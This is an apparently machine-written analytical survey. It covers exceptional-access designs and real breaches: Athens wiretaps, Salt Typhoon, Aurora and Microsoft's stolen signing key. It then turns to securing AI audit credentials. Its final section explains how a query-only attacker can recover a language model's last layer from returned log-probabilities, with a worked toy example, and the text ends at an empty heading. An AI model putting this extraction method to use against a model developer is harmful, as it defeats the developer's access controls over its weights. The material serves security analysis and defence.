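Apple addressed this with the Cloud Key Vault, a set of hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant computers made to hold keys. The phone encrypts the PIN-protected backup a second time, and only the vault can remove that outer layer. The vault allows ten guesses and then makes the backup permanently unreadable, so a thief has a 0.1% chance of guessing a randomly chosen four-digit PIN. To prevent its own staff from changing the rules, Apple destroyed the access cards needed to load new code.

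Tait (2016), in *Apple at BlackHat*, argued that Apple's Cloud Key Vault did what critics of key escrow had called reckless or impossible. Tait, a former security specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said that Apple was using a high-value key at scale while keeping it safe from hackers and its own employees. If Apple could do that for backups, he argued, critics were wrong to claim that nobody knew how to do it for police access. Steven Bellovin, who co-wrote *Keys Under Doormats*, replied in *Does Apple's Cloud Key Vault Answer the Key Escrow Question?* (2016) that Apple had conceded nothing, though he thought it was taking a serious risk by keeping backup keys at all.

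*Apple's Cloud Key Vault, Exceptional Access, and False Equivalences* (Specter, 2016), a reply written on behalf of the Doormats group, states that the vault gives access only to the customer, who knows the PIN. To serve police, the vault would also have to obey commands from Apple or a government to decrypt. Someone would have to sign those commands with another key every time any agency in more than a hundred countries made a valid request. The paper argues that such frequent use drastically raises the chance that the key will be stolen, lost or misused.

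Bellovin's slides *Keys Under Doormats*, named after the report, compare how often a company would use two kinds of key. It uses the key that signs its software updates tens of times a year, and might manage to protect it, but it would use a police access key tens of times a day or more. Suppose, for illustration, that each use has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing the key. The annual risk would then be 0.03% at 30 uses a year and about 10% at 30 uses a day.

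Tait's reply, *Apple's Cloud Key Vault and Secure Law Enforcement Access* (2016), corrects Specter's claim that the vault contains no private key belonging to Apple. Apple's security guide refers to one, and the whole design depends on it. Destroying the access cards froze the vault's code but left the key in place. This also weakens the argument from frequency, because the vault uses that key whenever a customer recovers a backup, so a key that never leaves the hardware can apparently stay secure despite frequent use.

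Frequent use of an escrowed key makes a wrong decision to use it more likely. For Apple's vault, the decision is easy because the PIN either matches or doesn't. For a police request, people have to check that the court order is genuine and that the right officer sent it, because fixed code in a sealed box can't. Those people can make mistakes, take bribes or act under threat. *Keys Under Doormats* was therefore right that police access would be riskier than Apple's backups, but the extra risk lies mainly with the people and credentials that authorise each request.

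Tait then proposed an "Access Key Vault". Each phone would store its own decryption key, sealed so that only the vault could open it. Police would have to seize the phone, extract the sealed key and bring it to the vault, which would permanently record the request before releasing the phone's key. The master key would never leave the vault. This deals with much of the concern about concentrated targets, because an intruder who tricked the vault would still need to have each phone in hand. In his slides, Bellovin agrees that for this reason devices are an easier case than communications.

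The second answer from Landau and her *Doormats* colleagues, in *Exceptional Access* (Landau, 2016), was that the vault itself would become a target. A government could coerce a technician, or force Apple to hand over a vault and then use it or break into it, and hardware security modules have rarely proved perfect. Tait's permanent record would expose a dishonest request made through the vault, but not the use of an extracted master key to open phones elsewhere. Landau and her colleagues also asked whether China would insist on its own vault. Tait regarded such questions as political, and Apple already handled legal requests from many countries. His complaint is reasonable as to who gets to answer these questions, but the answers also affect the engineering, because a vault in a second country is a second machine to protect.

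Both sides accept that police would get into some phones anyway. Bellovin recommends that police hack suspects' devices and put more resources into forensics. Tait considers police hacking far more dangerous than a carefully built access system, because it is harder to oversee. Neither side measured whether hacking or an access system is riskier, though much of their disagreement is about that question.

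### Splitting the key

Tait preferred to divide the vault's power among several organisations, so that each had to take part in a decryption. Clipper's two agents were an early version of this. Splitting a key protects it from a single thief or corrupt employee, but Tait thought the greater benefit was legal, because a second organisation can examine the court order and veto the decryption. Splitting keys would not have stopped Blaze's attack, which made the escrowed keys useless without touching them.

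The 1998 critics accepted that splitting a key reduces the risk of theft, but pointed out that splitting it in two at least doubles the agents' costs, because each half needs its own secure facility and staff. Intruders could also attack the system that reassembles the key, or the reassembled key itself. In 2015 the critics went further, saying that rapid access would make it impractical to split keys or store them offline, as engineers normally would with such valuable secrets.

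The strength of this objection depends on how quickly police need access. Police with a locked phone in evidence can often wait for officials at three organisations to read a court order, but police who want to hear a kidnapper's call as it happens can't. Tait's design is for locked phones, while the 1998 report was mostly about a two-hour rule that also covered communications, so the two sides were partly discussing different systems. Splitting looks workable for seized devices if governments accept delays and refusals, but it is much less useful for live interception.

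### Designs that limit abuse

Cryptographers have since tried to limit access mathematically, so that users don't have to rely only on officials' good behaviour. Goh, Boneh and colleagues showed how to add key recovery to two widely used security protocols, SSL/TLS and SSH, so that nobody can remove the recovery channel without breaking the connection. That would stop the kind of evasion Blaze found in Clipper. But the resulting traffic is indistinguishable from ordinary traffic, so users can't tell from the network whether a program contains the channel, and abuse would be harder to notice.

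Other designs make access expensive or slow. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) describes a 2018 scheme by Wright and Varia in which police must solve a costly computing puzzle to recover a key. This discourages mass surveillance because unlocking a thousand messages costs far more than unlocking one. The expense is less of an obstacle to a wealthy government with a few targets, and the scheme has no technical means of making its use public. In another design from the survey, which resembles Tait's, the phone encrypts its master key for the manufacturer, which helps police open the phone. The design includes safeguards against mass unlocking, an enforced delay and a way to reveal afterwards that someone has unlocked the phone, but the manufacturer must still guard a key.

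A third approach tries to make secret use impossible. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) explains "transparent decryption", in which several trustees hold shares of the key and use them only if the request appears in a log that the people affected can check. If the log gives inconsistent answers or someone blocks access to it, users should assume that their data has been decrypted. The log reveals misuse but doesn't prevent it, and enough dishonest trustees could combine their shares without recording anything. Transparent decryption also conflicts with covert wiretaps, which are useless once the suspect knows about them. Bates and colleagues, whose work *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* also covers, proposed a way for the public to audit wiretaps without exposing the investigations.

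The conditions for acceptable access are still hard to satisfy together. *Seldom* (2024), a design for an anonymity network that can identify selected users, requires that only authorised bodies have access, that they visibly lose it if they abuse it, and that police can act swiftly when someone is in imminent danger. It also allows requests to be refused on ethical grounds. Speed makes it harder to judge when to refuse, because a trustee who has ten minutes to answer, rather than a week, can do little more than check that the request is in the log, with no time to read the court order and call the judge.

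## Wiretapping systems used by intruders: Athens and the US carriers

Telephone companies have run access channels for police for decades, so their networks offer more direct evidence than escrowed keys on whether intruders will use such a channel. The channel, called lawful intercept, carries out court-ordered wiretaps in telephone and internet networks. Critics of exceptional access often cite its abuse, but a break-in at a company with a wiretapping system does not show that the system was to blame. The intruder may have come in through the system or used it to do more damage after getting in another way, or it may have been just one of many systems in a network the intruder already controlled.

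### How a switch taps a call

A switch is a computer that connects two phone lines to make a call. A mobile phone encrypts its radio link to the nearest base station, but the call then crosses the carrier's core network unencrypted, so a switch there can copy it. Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens Affair*, a 2007 article for IEEE Spectrum, explain how this worked on the AXE, a line of switches made by the Swedish company Ericsson:

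1. A police officer gets a warrant from a court and takes it to the phone company.
2. An employee enters the request in a program called the interception management system (IMS), which keeps a list of requested taps.
3. Software inside the switch, the remote-control equipment subsystem (RES), adds the number to its own list of active taps.
4. When the target is on a call, the RES copies the conversation into a second data stream, while the original stream still connects the two callers.
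5. The switch sends the copy to a delivery point, which is a phone line that the police use.

An auditor can compare the two lists. If a number is on the RES list but not the IMS list, someone has probably tapped it without a recorded request. This check works only if the company has both lists and the switch reports its own list accurately, and neither was true in Athens.

### Half an intercept system in Athens

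Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile carrier, upgraded its AXE switches in early 2003. The new software included the RES but not the IMS, an optional product that Vodafone had not bought. The switches could therefore tap calls, but the company had no official tool for ordering taps and no list of requests to check active taps against. Greece's decree on the procedures for lawful interception did not take effect until March 2005.

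Vodafone and Ericsson disagreed about who knew of the intercept software. According to a press report quoted in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006), Vodafone claimed not to know that its equipment contained even the basic elements of such software, and Ericsson never told Vodafone's top managers in Greece. Prevelakis and Spinellis, however, cite a letter from Ericsson that came with the upgrade and mentioned the RES. Both accounts could be true, since a letter about a software release may never reach senior managers. Either way, Vodafone had little reason to monitor a function it didn't use.

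Between 4 and 10 August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics opened, unknown intruders installed their own software in three Vodafone exchanges, and in October they added a fourth. They used a feature meant for maintenance. A switch has to run for years without a restart, which would cut off calls, including emergency calls, so Ericsson designed its AXE switches to accept changes while running. The AXE software consisted of about 1,760 blocks, each with a small "correction area" of memory. To patch a block, a technician replaces one instruction with a jump to new code in the correction area.

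The intruders patched 29 blocks in this way, adding the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of code. Their software used the RES directly to copy calls, bypassing the IMS, which would have made auditable records. The switch then sent each copy to one of the intruders' prepaid mobile phones instead of a police line. It also sent these "shadow phones" text messages with the location of the tapped phone and other details of the call.

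Much of the code served to hide the rest:

- It kept the tapped numbers in its own part of the switch's memory, outside the official register of taps.
- It changed the command that lists active blocks, so that the blocks involved in interception didn't appear.
- It probably also changed the command that prints checksums, the short codes that technicians use to verify that a block is unaltered. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect this because routine checks found nothing wrong.
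- It gave the intruders a way back in. Typing six spaces after a harmless command turned off the transaction log, along with the alarm that should have reported this, and unlocked the interception commands.

Prevelakis and Spinellis say the missing IMS contributed to the intruders' success, but buying it might not have exposed the intruders. An audit compares the list of requests with the switch's register of taps, and the intruders' taps were not in that register. The IMS could still have helped indirectly, because the company would have had to assign staff to run it, and they might have noticed something odd. To catch this intrusion, an auditor needed evidence that the rogue code couldn't edit, because a compromised switch's own records are unreliable.

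### The tapped phones

ADAE, the Greek authority for communications privacy, inspected Vodafone 13 times and Ericsson's Greek offices seven times. Its annual report for 2006, *Έκθεση Πεπραγμένων Έτους 2006*, gives the official count of tapped lines as 106. They belonged to the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, naval staff, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy, among others. Nobody has found any recordings, so the number of calls the intruders heard is unknown.

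Official accounts and the IEEE article differ on when the tapping started. *Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece*, a European Court of Human Rights judgment about the death of a Vodafone engineer, repeats a Greek minister's statement that the tapping began in June 2004 and used fourteen shadow phones. According to the article's timeline, the intruders registered five phones in June and nine more on 4 August, which gives the same total, but the software that tapped calls was not on the switches until August. The intruders therefore seem to have started their preparations in June.

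### How the taps came to light, and what Vodafone lost

On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their software, and an error in the update interfered with text messages arriving from another carrier. The undelivered messages triggered an automatic failure report, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate what looked like an ordinary fault.

Ericsson's investigators started with the "dumps", copies that each switch regularly made of all its programs and data. The rogue code could falsify a running switch's answers to commands, but the dumps still contained the code. The investigators found two areas of memory that held the tapped numbers, then the code itself. They could work out from older dumps when the tapping had taken place and who had called whom. Ericsson informed Vodafone on 4 March, 39 days after the faulty update.

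In the meantime Vodafone had nearly lost some of the evidence by accident. A routine upgrade on 11 February replaced the software at one exchange and erased the rogue code there, apparently without anyone noticing it.

Vodafone isolated the code on 7 March, and the next day its chief executive ordered technicians to remove it. Other evidence disappeared as well:

| Evidence | What happened to it | What it might have shown |
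|---|---|---|
| Transaction logs of the exchanges | Vodafone kept them for five days, because billing data needed the disk space | The commands that installed the software |
| Access logs on two of the three servers used to manage the exchanges | An upgrade in July 2005 erased them, and Vodafone had kept no backups, contrary to its own policy | Which accounts the intruders used |
| Visitor books for one exchange | Vodafone destroyed them once a six-month retention period had passed | Who was in the building when the software changed |
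| Signals from the shadow phones | The phones went silent | Where the listeners were |

The visitor books mattered because, according to a state report, the last person to access the exchange before the text messages failed had been issued a visitor's badge. The transaction logs could also have been useful. The intruders could switch them off, but that ability came with the rogue software and may not have covered its first installation. However, the archive kept logs for only five days, so it could not have preserved any entries from the installation for seven months.

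Prevelakis and Spinellis argue that the early removal almost certainly alerted the intruders, who could then turn off the shadow phones before anyone located them. Their timeline makes this less certain, because it shows no further calls by the phones from 4 March, three days before Vodafone acted. The phones rarely made calls of their own, so the silence may mean little, but the intruders may already have known. Vodafone's chief executive said that the company had to act at once. That is understandable given that the prime minister's phone was tapped, but he told the prime minister's office only on 10 March, and nobody at the company contacted ADAE directly.

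ADAE fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006. Its list of charges shows what the regulator expected from the operator of an intercept-capable network:

| Charge | Fine |
|---|---|
| Breach of confidentiality through the rogue software, at €500,000 for each of 106 lines | €53 million |
| Obstructing ADAE's work | €15 million |
| Failing to inform ADAE | €1.5 million |
| Stopping the rogue software | €1.5 million |
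| Failing to warn subscribers of the security risk | €1.5 million |
| Failing to protect confidentiality in connection with alarms at the exchanges | €1.5 million |
| Inadequate security measures | €1.5 million |
| Breach of confidentiality without following the legal procedure for interception | €0.5 million |

Vodafone called the fine groundless and planned to challenge it in court, according to the digital-rights group EDRi. ADAE also fined Ericsson, which disputed the decision and told Reuters it would appeal, The Register (2007) reported. Prevelakis and Spinellis object to this approach altogether, arguing that treating the operator as a scapegoat encourages companies to hide incidents. They would prefer a system like the one for aviation safety, where agencies monitor companies closely before anything goes wrong. Their concern is reasonable, but it does little to excuse the obstruction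 that accounted for €15 million of Vodafone's fine.

No court has settled who was behind the intrusion. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for an alleged American intelligence officer.

### Did the intercept function cause the Athens breach?

The intruders got into the exchanges either remotely or with help from an insider, not through the intercept function. They then used the ordinary patching mechanism, which every AXE switch had for reasons unrelated to wiretaps. A carrier with no intercept software would have been just as open to someone who could patch its switches.

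But once the intruders were inside, the RES let them copy live calls and route the copies elsewhere. Without it, they would have had to write their own code to do this on an obscure system that also had to keep serving its customers. People who could write 6,500 lines of hidden code might have managed that too, but it would have taken longer and created more opportunities for the kind of mistake that eventually exposed them. The RES therefore greatly increased the harm, and may have made the operation worth attempting.

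Cryptographers who opposed key escrow drew a similar conclusion. Spinellis notes on his website that Matt Blaze, who broke the Clipper chip's access mechanism, saw the case as evidence that intercept interfaces become inviting targets. Steven Bellovin agreed in *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007), but put the importance of logging and process first. He pointed out that the logs that matter may not be security logs. In Athens, the ones that mattered were a failure report about text messages and a backup meant for recovering from crashes.

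The Athens case supports Bellovin's lesson about logs more strongly than it supports a general argument against intercept systems. Vodafone had the dangerous part of such a system without the part that supervises it, and it kept too few records to identify who had used it. A carrier with a complete system, separate monitoring and longer log retention would have been a harder target, though nobody knows by how much.

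### Salt Typhoon: what the US agencies confirmed

In the autumn of 2024, American newspapers reported that hackers working for China, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of the largest US carriers. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), requires US carriers to build wiretapping capability into their networks, so many commentators took the news as proof that the critics of exceptional access were right.

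The official account is narrower. On 13 November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint statement, published by CISA (2024), that listed three kinds of harm. The press accounts went further on most points:

| Subject | FBI and CISA | Press and trade accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders | Actors affiliated with China | Salt Typhoon, a Chinese government group |
| Carriers | "Multiple telecommunications companies", none of them named | AT&T and Verizon in most accounts, with Lumen or T-Mobile |
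| Call records | Theft of customers' call records | The same |
| Content | Compromise of the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics | Live phone calls of specific targets |
| Court-ordered surveillance | Copying of "certain information" that was subject to law enforcement requests under court orders | Access to the systems that carriers use to carry out such orders |

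The names AT&T, Verizon and Lumen come from reporting by the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times, which The Record's *US agencies confirm Beijing-linked telecom breach involving call records of politicians, wiretaps* cites alongside the statement. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, listed the surveillance systems themselves among what the hackers obtained, and reported that the FBI would not say whether the hackers had accessed classified material.

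Some outlets merged the two accounts. TechRadar's *FBI confirms Chinese hackers accessed US government official devices, networks* wrongly claimed that the statement had confirmed the infiltration of a US wiretap system. The statement's wording about court orders could describe at least three things: the names of people under surveillance, the content of their tapped calls, or ordinary customer records that a carrier had gathered in response to a court order. An intruder would probably need to reach the intercept system to get the content of calls. The customer records might be on an office file server, and a list of names could be in either place.

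TechTarget similarly wrote that the statement confirmed the Journal's report on Salt Typhoon, although the agencies named neither the group nor any carrier. The newspapers may still be right, since the statement is consistent with their reports and agencies have good reasons not to describe a breach in their own surveillance arrangements. The agencies also warned that they expected to learn more. But they confirmed only that intruders copied court-order material, and the claim that intruders operated or read the wiretapping systems comes from press reports.

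In August 2025, US agencies and partners in twelve other countries published technical advice about a Chinese hacking campaign that overlaps with Salt Typhoon. The agencies described intruders who exploited publicly known flaws in routers and similar equipment, and said they had not seen any use of previously unknown flaws. This suggests that the intruders got in through the ordinary network.

In January 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that CALEA, the intercept law, obliges carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception. Under new leadership, the Commission withdrew the ruling in November 2025, saying that it had misread the law and that the ruling would not have worked. As of the start of 2026, federal law still required carriers to be able to wiretap, but they no longer had the broader duty to protect their networks.

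The public evidence suggests that Salt Typhoon did not get in through lawful intercept systems. Carriers keep call records to bill customers and run their networks, so the intruders could have stolen those records even if there were no wiretapping law. It is harder to judge whether intercept systems contributed to the theft of private communications. The intruders may have used intercept functions to collect them, as in Athens, or copied traffic from routers they already controlled, and it is not clear from the statement which they did.

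Carriers hold the court-order material, by contrast, only because they assist with surveillance, so the surveillance arrangements did increase the harm, even on the narrowest reading of the official statement. How much depends on what the intruders copied. A few old customer records would be a minor loss compared with the call records, but a current list of wiretap targets could warn foreign spies that the FBI was watching them.

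ASIS International reports that US officials responded to the breach partly by recommending that Americans use encrypted communications. If a call is encrypted all the way from one phone to the other, a switch can still copy it, but the copy is unreadable without the key. This protects the call from both intruders and lawful wiretaps at the switch, so the advice conflicted with the access American police had been requesting since Clipper.

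### Google's records of surveillance orders

An earlier intrusion shows that a list of surveillance targets is valuable by itself. According to iTnews' *Google hackers wanted intel on Chinese spook monitoring*, hackers broke into Google in 2009 and 2010 as part of Aurora, a campaign that used malicious PDF files to breach more than 30 companies. The hackers were first known for targeting Chinese human rights activists. Three years later, Nakashima (2013) reported in the Washington Post's *Chinese hackers who breached Google gained access to sensitive data*, citing current and former officials, that they had also reached a database of US surveillance targets.

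The database reportedly covered several years. TechCentral.ie's *Aurora hackers may have accessed law enforcement targets* reports that it held thousands of court orders from around the United States to monitor suspects' email, along with classified orders issued under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The officials thought the hackers wanted to learn which Chinese agents in the United States were under surveillance. An agent who knew they were being watched could destroy evidence or leave the country. Nakashima cautions that it was unclear how much the hackers had discovered.

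Nothing in these accounts suggests that the hackers entered through Google's system for handling court orders. The malicious files would have worked just as well at a company that received no court orders, and most of the other victims were presumably breached for other reasons. But if the officials were right about what the hackers reached, the records added to the harm, as in the carriers' case. The records may also have been part of the motive, which would make this the only one of the three cases with direct testimony that surveillance information attracted the intruders. That testimony is anonymous and describes what the breach "appears" to have been aimed at.

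The Google case is also weaker evidence against built-in wiretapping than it first seems. The hackers reportedly reached records about surveillance, but there is no report that they used Google's systems to monitor anyone. Even a company that answers court orders by hand, with no automated access for police, has to record whom it was asked to monitor so that it can later show it obeyed the law.

Those records correspond to the list of requests that Vodafone lacked. An auditor in Athens could have compared such a list with the taps on the switches, but the similar list at Google was itself worth stealing. Making the log tamper-evident doesn't solve this problem, because that reveals changes to the entries but doesn't stop an intruder from reading them.

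## One stolen signing key: the Microsoft email breach of 2023

In May 2023 an espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email in Microsoft's cloud, including that of the US commerce secretary. Investigators tie the group to China, and Google has linked it to the Aurora hackers. Storm-0558 had a copy of a cryptographic key that Microsoft made in 2016, which let it forge proof of identity without anyone's password. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body, which interviewed 20 organisations, including Microsoft.

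### What a signing key does

When someone logs in to a cloud service, an identity system checks the password and gives the browser an access token, a short file that identifies the user and specifies what they may open. (These tokens are unrelated to the ones a language model produces.) The mail server never receives the password. It accepts the access token because the identity system has signed it with a private key, and the server can check the signature with the matching public key.

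In a toy version, the token's contents are reduced to the number 4, the private key is 7, and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. To sign, the identity system raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. The mail server raises 16 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the token. If a user alters the token so that its contents are reduced to 5, the signature still gives 4, which no longer matches. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the private key from the public one.

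The server can't tell the identity system from a thief who has the same private key. The thief can write a token that names any user, sign it and open that user's mailbox. Strong passwords and second login steps don't help, because the identity system checks them only before it issues a token.

### How a consumer key opened business mail

Microsoft ran one identity system for personal accounts, such as Hotmail, and another for businesses and governments, each with its own signing keys. The consumer system was more than 20 years old, and staff replaced its keys by hand. Microsoft had meant to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing consumer keys altogether after the manual process contributed to a major cloud outage. It had no alarm for keys that were too old. Microsoft later described the 2016 key as inactive, but in 2023 its mail services still accepted tokens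 signed with it.

Tokens signed with a consumer key should have given access only to consumer mail. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces the flaw to September 2018, when the company began publishing the public keys for consumer and business accounts in one place. Microsoft told developers in its documentation to check which kind of account each key was for, but its software library for checking signatures didn't do this automatically. In 2022 the mail developers switched to the combined list and wrongly assumed that the library did the whole check. Their servers then checked that a token was signed with a Microsoft key, but not that the key was valid for business accounts.

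If the intruders stole the key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, it probably couldn't open business email at the time. A software change a year later, unrelated to how Microsoft stored the key, made that possible.

Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) describes a second flaw. The service that issued tokens for mailboxes accepted one of its own earlier tokens and returned a new one, so the intruders could renew their access without forging a token each time.

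### Who was affected

The intruders read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China and a congressman on the armed services committee. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before the secretary of state visited Beijing. They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

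These numbers reflect what the intruders chose to read. According to the Board, the key and the flaw together gave access to essentially any account in the world on Exchange Online, Microsoft's business email service. The key could also have given access to other applications that accepted Microsoft's consumer logins or checked tokens improperly. Microsoft is confident from its logs that the intruders used the key only for email, and believes they limited themselves to avoid detection.

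### The customer who had logs

The State Department had written a rule to look for this kind of intrusion, whereas the Athens taps came to light through an unrelated fault in text messaging. The rule, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", used a log of each time an application opened items in a mailbox, and raised an alert when the pattern was unusual. It went off on 16 June 2023, a day after staff first noticed something odd. The activity could have been innocent and the rule had given false alarms before, but the department investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

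State had this log only because it paid for Microsoft's premium licence. CISA later re-enacted most of the intrusion and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided generating the log data, but Microsoft had not collected it for customers without the licence. The Commerce Department learned of its own breach from Microsoft, which first dated the intrusion to 21 June and later found access from 6 June. Commerce couldn't check for itself, because the detailed log recorded only activity after it was switched on. British investigators had the same problem. They spent two days gathering victims' phones and other devices because Microsoft at first suspected that the intruders were stealing genuine tokens from those devices.

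The log wasn't enough by itself, since the Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail. Microsoft also missed evidence that it could have searched for. On 26 June it discovered that a consumer key had signed tokens for business accounts. No Microsoft system ever did this, so the forged tokens were easy to find once someone searched for them, but Microsoft had no alert to catch them earlier. The Board thinks such an alert would probably have let Microsoft detect or stop the intrusion without State's help.

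### How the key got out

No one has established how the intruders obtained the key. In September 2023, Microsoft published what it called "the most probable mechanism". It wrote that the consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a "crash dump", a snapshot of its memory. The dump should have left out secrets, but a timing bug let the key in. Staff then moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the ordinary corporate network, where scanning tools missed the key. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft had no logs of the theft because it hadn't kept them long enough.

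Microsoft had never found a crash dump with the key in it. It realised soon after publication that the post was wrong and admitted this to the Board in November 2023. It corrected the post only on 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about its plans. In the correction, Microsoft also said that the bug affected whether the dump could leave the signing environment, not whether it could contain the key. Its leading hypothesis remained a looser version of the theory, in which some operational error let the key out and the intruders found it in the debugging environment.

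The looser version is plausible, because it requires only ordinary mistakes and Storm-0558 did break into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021. The group got in through the compromised device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft had bought in 2020. However, no direct evidence connects that break-in to the key. Microsoft considered 46 hypotheses, including a rogue insider and a quantum computer. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (April 2025) still referred to methods that "we suspect the actor used".

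A company that doesn't know how a key was stolen can't be sure it has fixed the weakness that allowed the theft. The Board also considered it unresolved whether the intruders had accessed other keys.

### Four properties that set the damage

The Board's recommendations cover many details of cloud identity systems, but most of the ones related to the damage concern four properties of a key.

| Property | The 2016 key | A practice that would have limited the damage |
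|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Still worked after about seven years | Automatic replacement, for example every month |
| Scope | All consumer accounts and, through the flaw, nearly all business mailboxes | Separate keys for separate customers |
| Storage | Insufficiently protected, though the route out is unknown | An isolated system that releases keys as rarely as possible |
| Detectability of use | Forged tokens set off no alarm at Microsoft | A record of every token issued, checked whenever someone presents one |

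The Board found that each practice was in use at one or more major cloud providers, so Microsoft could not argue that they were impractical. Google, for instance, had redesigned its identity system after Aurora to rely on recorded tokens as far as possible. This method doesn't work when another company's service relies on the provider's logins.

None of the four is enough on its own. Monthly replacement would have made a key stolen in 2021 useless long before May 2023, but an intruder who still had access could have stolen the next one. Separate keys for each customer do little against someone who copies the whole key store. A record of issued tokens would have exposed the forgeries no matter how the intruders got the key, so it is the best protection against a theft that nobody can explain.

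### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft replaced the stolen key by the end of June 2023 and revoked the other consumer signing keys. By September 2024 it had moved its consumer and business signing keys into hardware security modules, with the keys replaced automatically. By April 2025 the consumer signing service also ran on "confidential" virtual machines, which are designed to shield data from the rest of the cloud while it is being processed.

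Later changes addressed scope and detection, although the figures for them all come from Microsoft. In its summary of progress to November 2025, Microsoft reported that its standard libraries checked more than 94% of its internal business-account tokens, up from 90% in April. The remainder matters because a flaw like the one in the mail system can survive in custom checking code. Microsoft had also divided up many types of key and begun checking most critical tokens against issuance records. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reported that 98.7% of the credentials that could let an intruder move between its environments were isolated in July 2026, and that the company had more than 350 rules for detecting attacks.

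The company also adopted a two-year minimum for keeping security logs. Storm-0558 was inside the corporate network from April to August 2021, so by the time of State's alert in June 2023, a two-year archive would have been missing the first two months of the intrusion. The Board recommends keeping logs about a key for as long as the key is in use and at least two years afterwards, which would have covered the whole period.

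### A credential for an audit interface

The same properties apply to a credential that opens an audit interface on an AI model. Suppose an outside evaluator may query an unreleased, helpful-only model for 20 business days. The credential should expire automatically on the last day, because Microsoft's old key stayed valid when its retirement depended on staff. But a short lifetime is weak protection if the credential also opens the weights, because a thief has to copy them only once.

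Limiting what a credential permits therefore matters more for models than for mailboxes. The credential should specify the evaluator, the model and the permitted operations, and every service behind the interface has to check all three. A developer that gives evaluators accounts in its staff login system could easily repeat Microsoft's mistake. If the fine-tuning service and the log archive check only that the developer signed a token, an evaluator's token for running test prompts will also give access to both.

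Both the evaluator's credential and the developer's signing key need safe storage. The credential may be on a laptop outside the developer's control, and a thief who copies it can pose as that evaluator. Theft of the signing key is more dangerous because the thief can pose as any evaluator, including one whose test ended months ago. Tying a credential to one device protects against a copied credential but not a stolen signing key, since the thief can use the key to issue a new credential for their own device.

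Misuse of an audit credential is probably harder to detect than misuse of a mailbox. State's rule worked because applications open mail in fairly regular ways. Evaluators send strange and harmful prompts in bursts, so a thief who asks the model for help with a cyberattack may look like an evaluator. Checking tokens against a record of those issued would reveal a forged token, but not a genuine one that had been stolen. The evaluator is best placed to notice the theft, if the developer provides a log of sessions run under the evaluator's credentials. Times, network addresses and query counts would be enough to reveal a session the evaluator didn't run, so the log could leave out the unpublished test questions.

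## Recovering part of a model through its log-probabilities

A thief with an audit credential that permits only queries can still recover some of the model's weights. The interface returns log-probabilities with each answer, and the model's last layer leaves a pattern in them. In 2024 researchers used that pattern to copy the last layer of two OpenAI models through the public interface for less than $20. Audit interfaces may return more log-probabilities than the public one did, which would make the same method much cheaper.

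### Finding the width of a toy model

The last layer of a language model turns a short list of activations, whose length is the model's width, into a long list of logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each list of 32,000 logits depends on only a few thousand numbers.

The toy model from the first section has a width of two. Suppose its vocabulary also includes "rug" and "bed". The table shows its logits for three prompts. Prompt A produces the activations 1 and 2, prompt B produces 2 and 2, and prompt C produces 0 and 2. An attacker sees the logits but not the weights or activations.

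| Token | Weights | Logit, prompt A | Logit, prompt B | Logit, prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 1 and 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| sofa | 0.3 and 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| moon | −1 and 0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| rug | 0 and 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| bed | 1 and −1 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |

The attacker checks whether column C is a mixture of the other two, meaning some multiple of A plus some multiple of B. The rows for "mat" and "sofa" give two equations with one solution, C = 2 × A − B. The attacker then tests this solution on the other three rows. For "moon", 2 × (−1) − (−2) = 0, which matches column C, and "rug" and "bed" match too. Unrelated numbers would almost never fit all three.

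Column B is not a multiple of column A, so the table has two independent columns. The number of independent columns is called the rank. It stays at two however many prompts the attacker adds, because every column is the first activation times the list of first weights, plus the second activation times the list of second weights. The rank therefore equals the width.

The attacker can also keep columns A and B as a substitute for the last layer. "Mat" then has the weights 2 and 3 instead of 1 and 0.5, but every output is still a mixture of the two columns. The attacker can't tell from the outputs which version is real, because a model with doubled weights and halved activations would produce the same logits. The attacker therefore has the layer "up to a linear transformation", which here means that a two-by-two grid of numbers remains unknown.

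Computers round their numbers, so no column is an exact mixture of the others. Attackers therefore use singular value decomposition, which sorts the independent directions in the data by size, and look for a sudden drop in size. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tried this on open models. For one with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. For GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of the published 768, and then found that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

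### Getting the numbers out of a public interface

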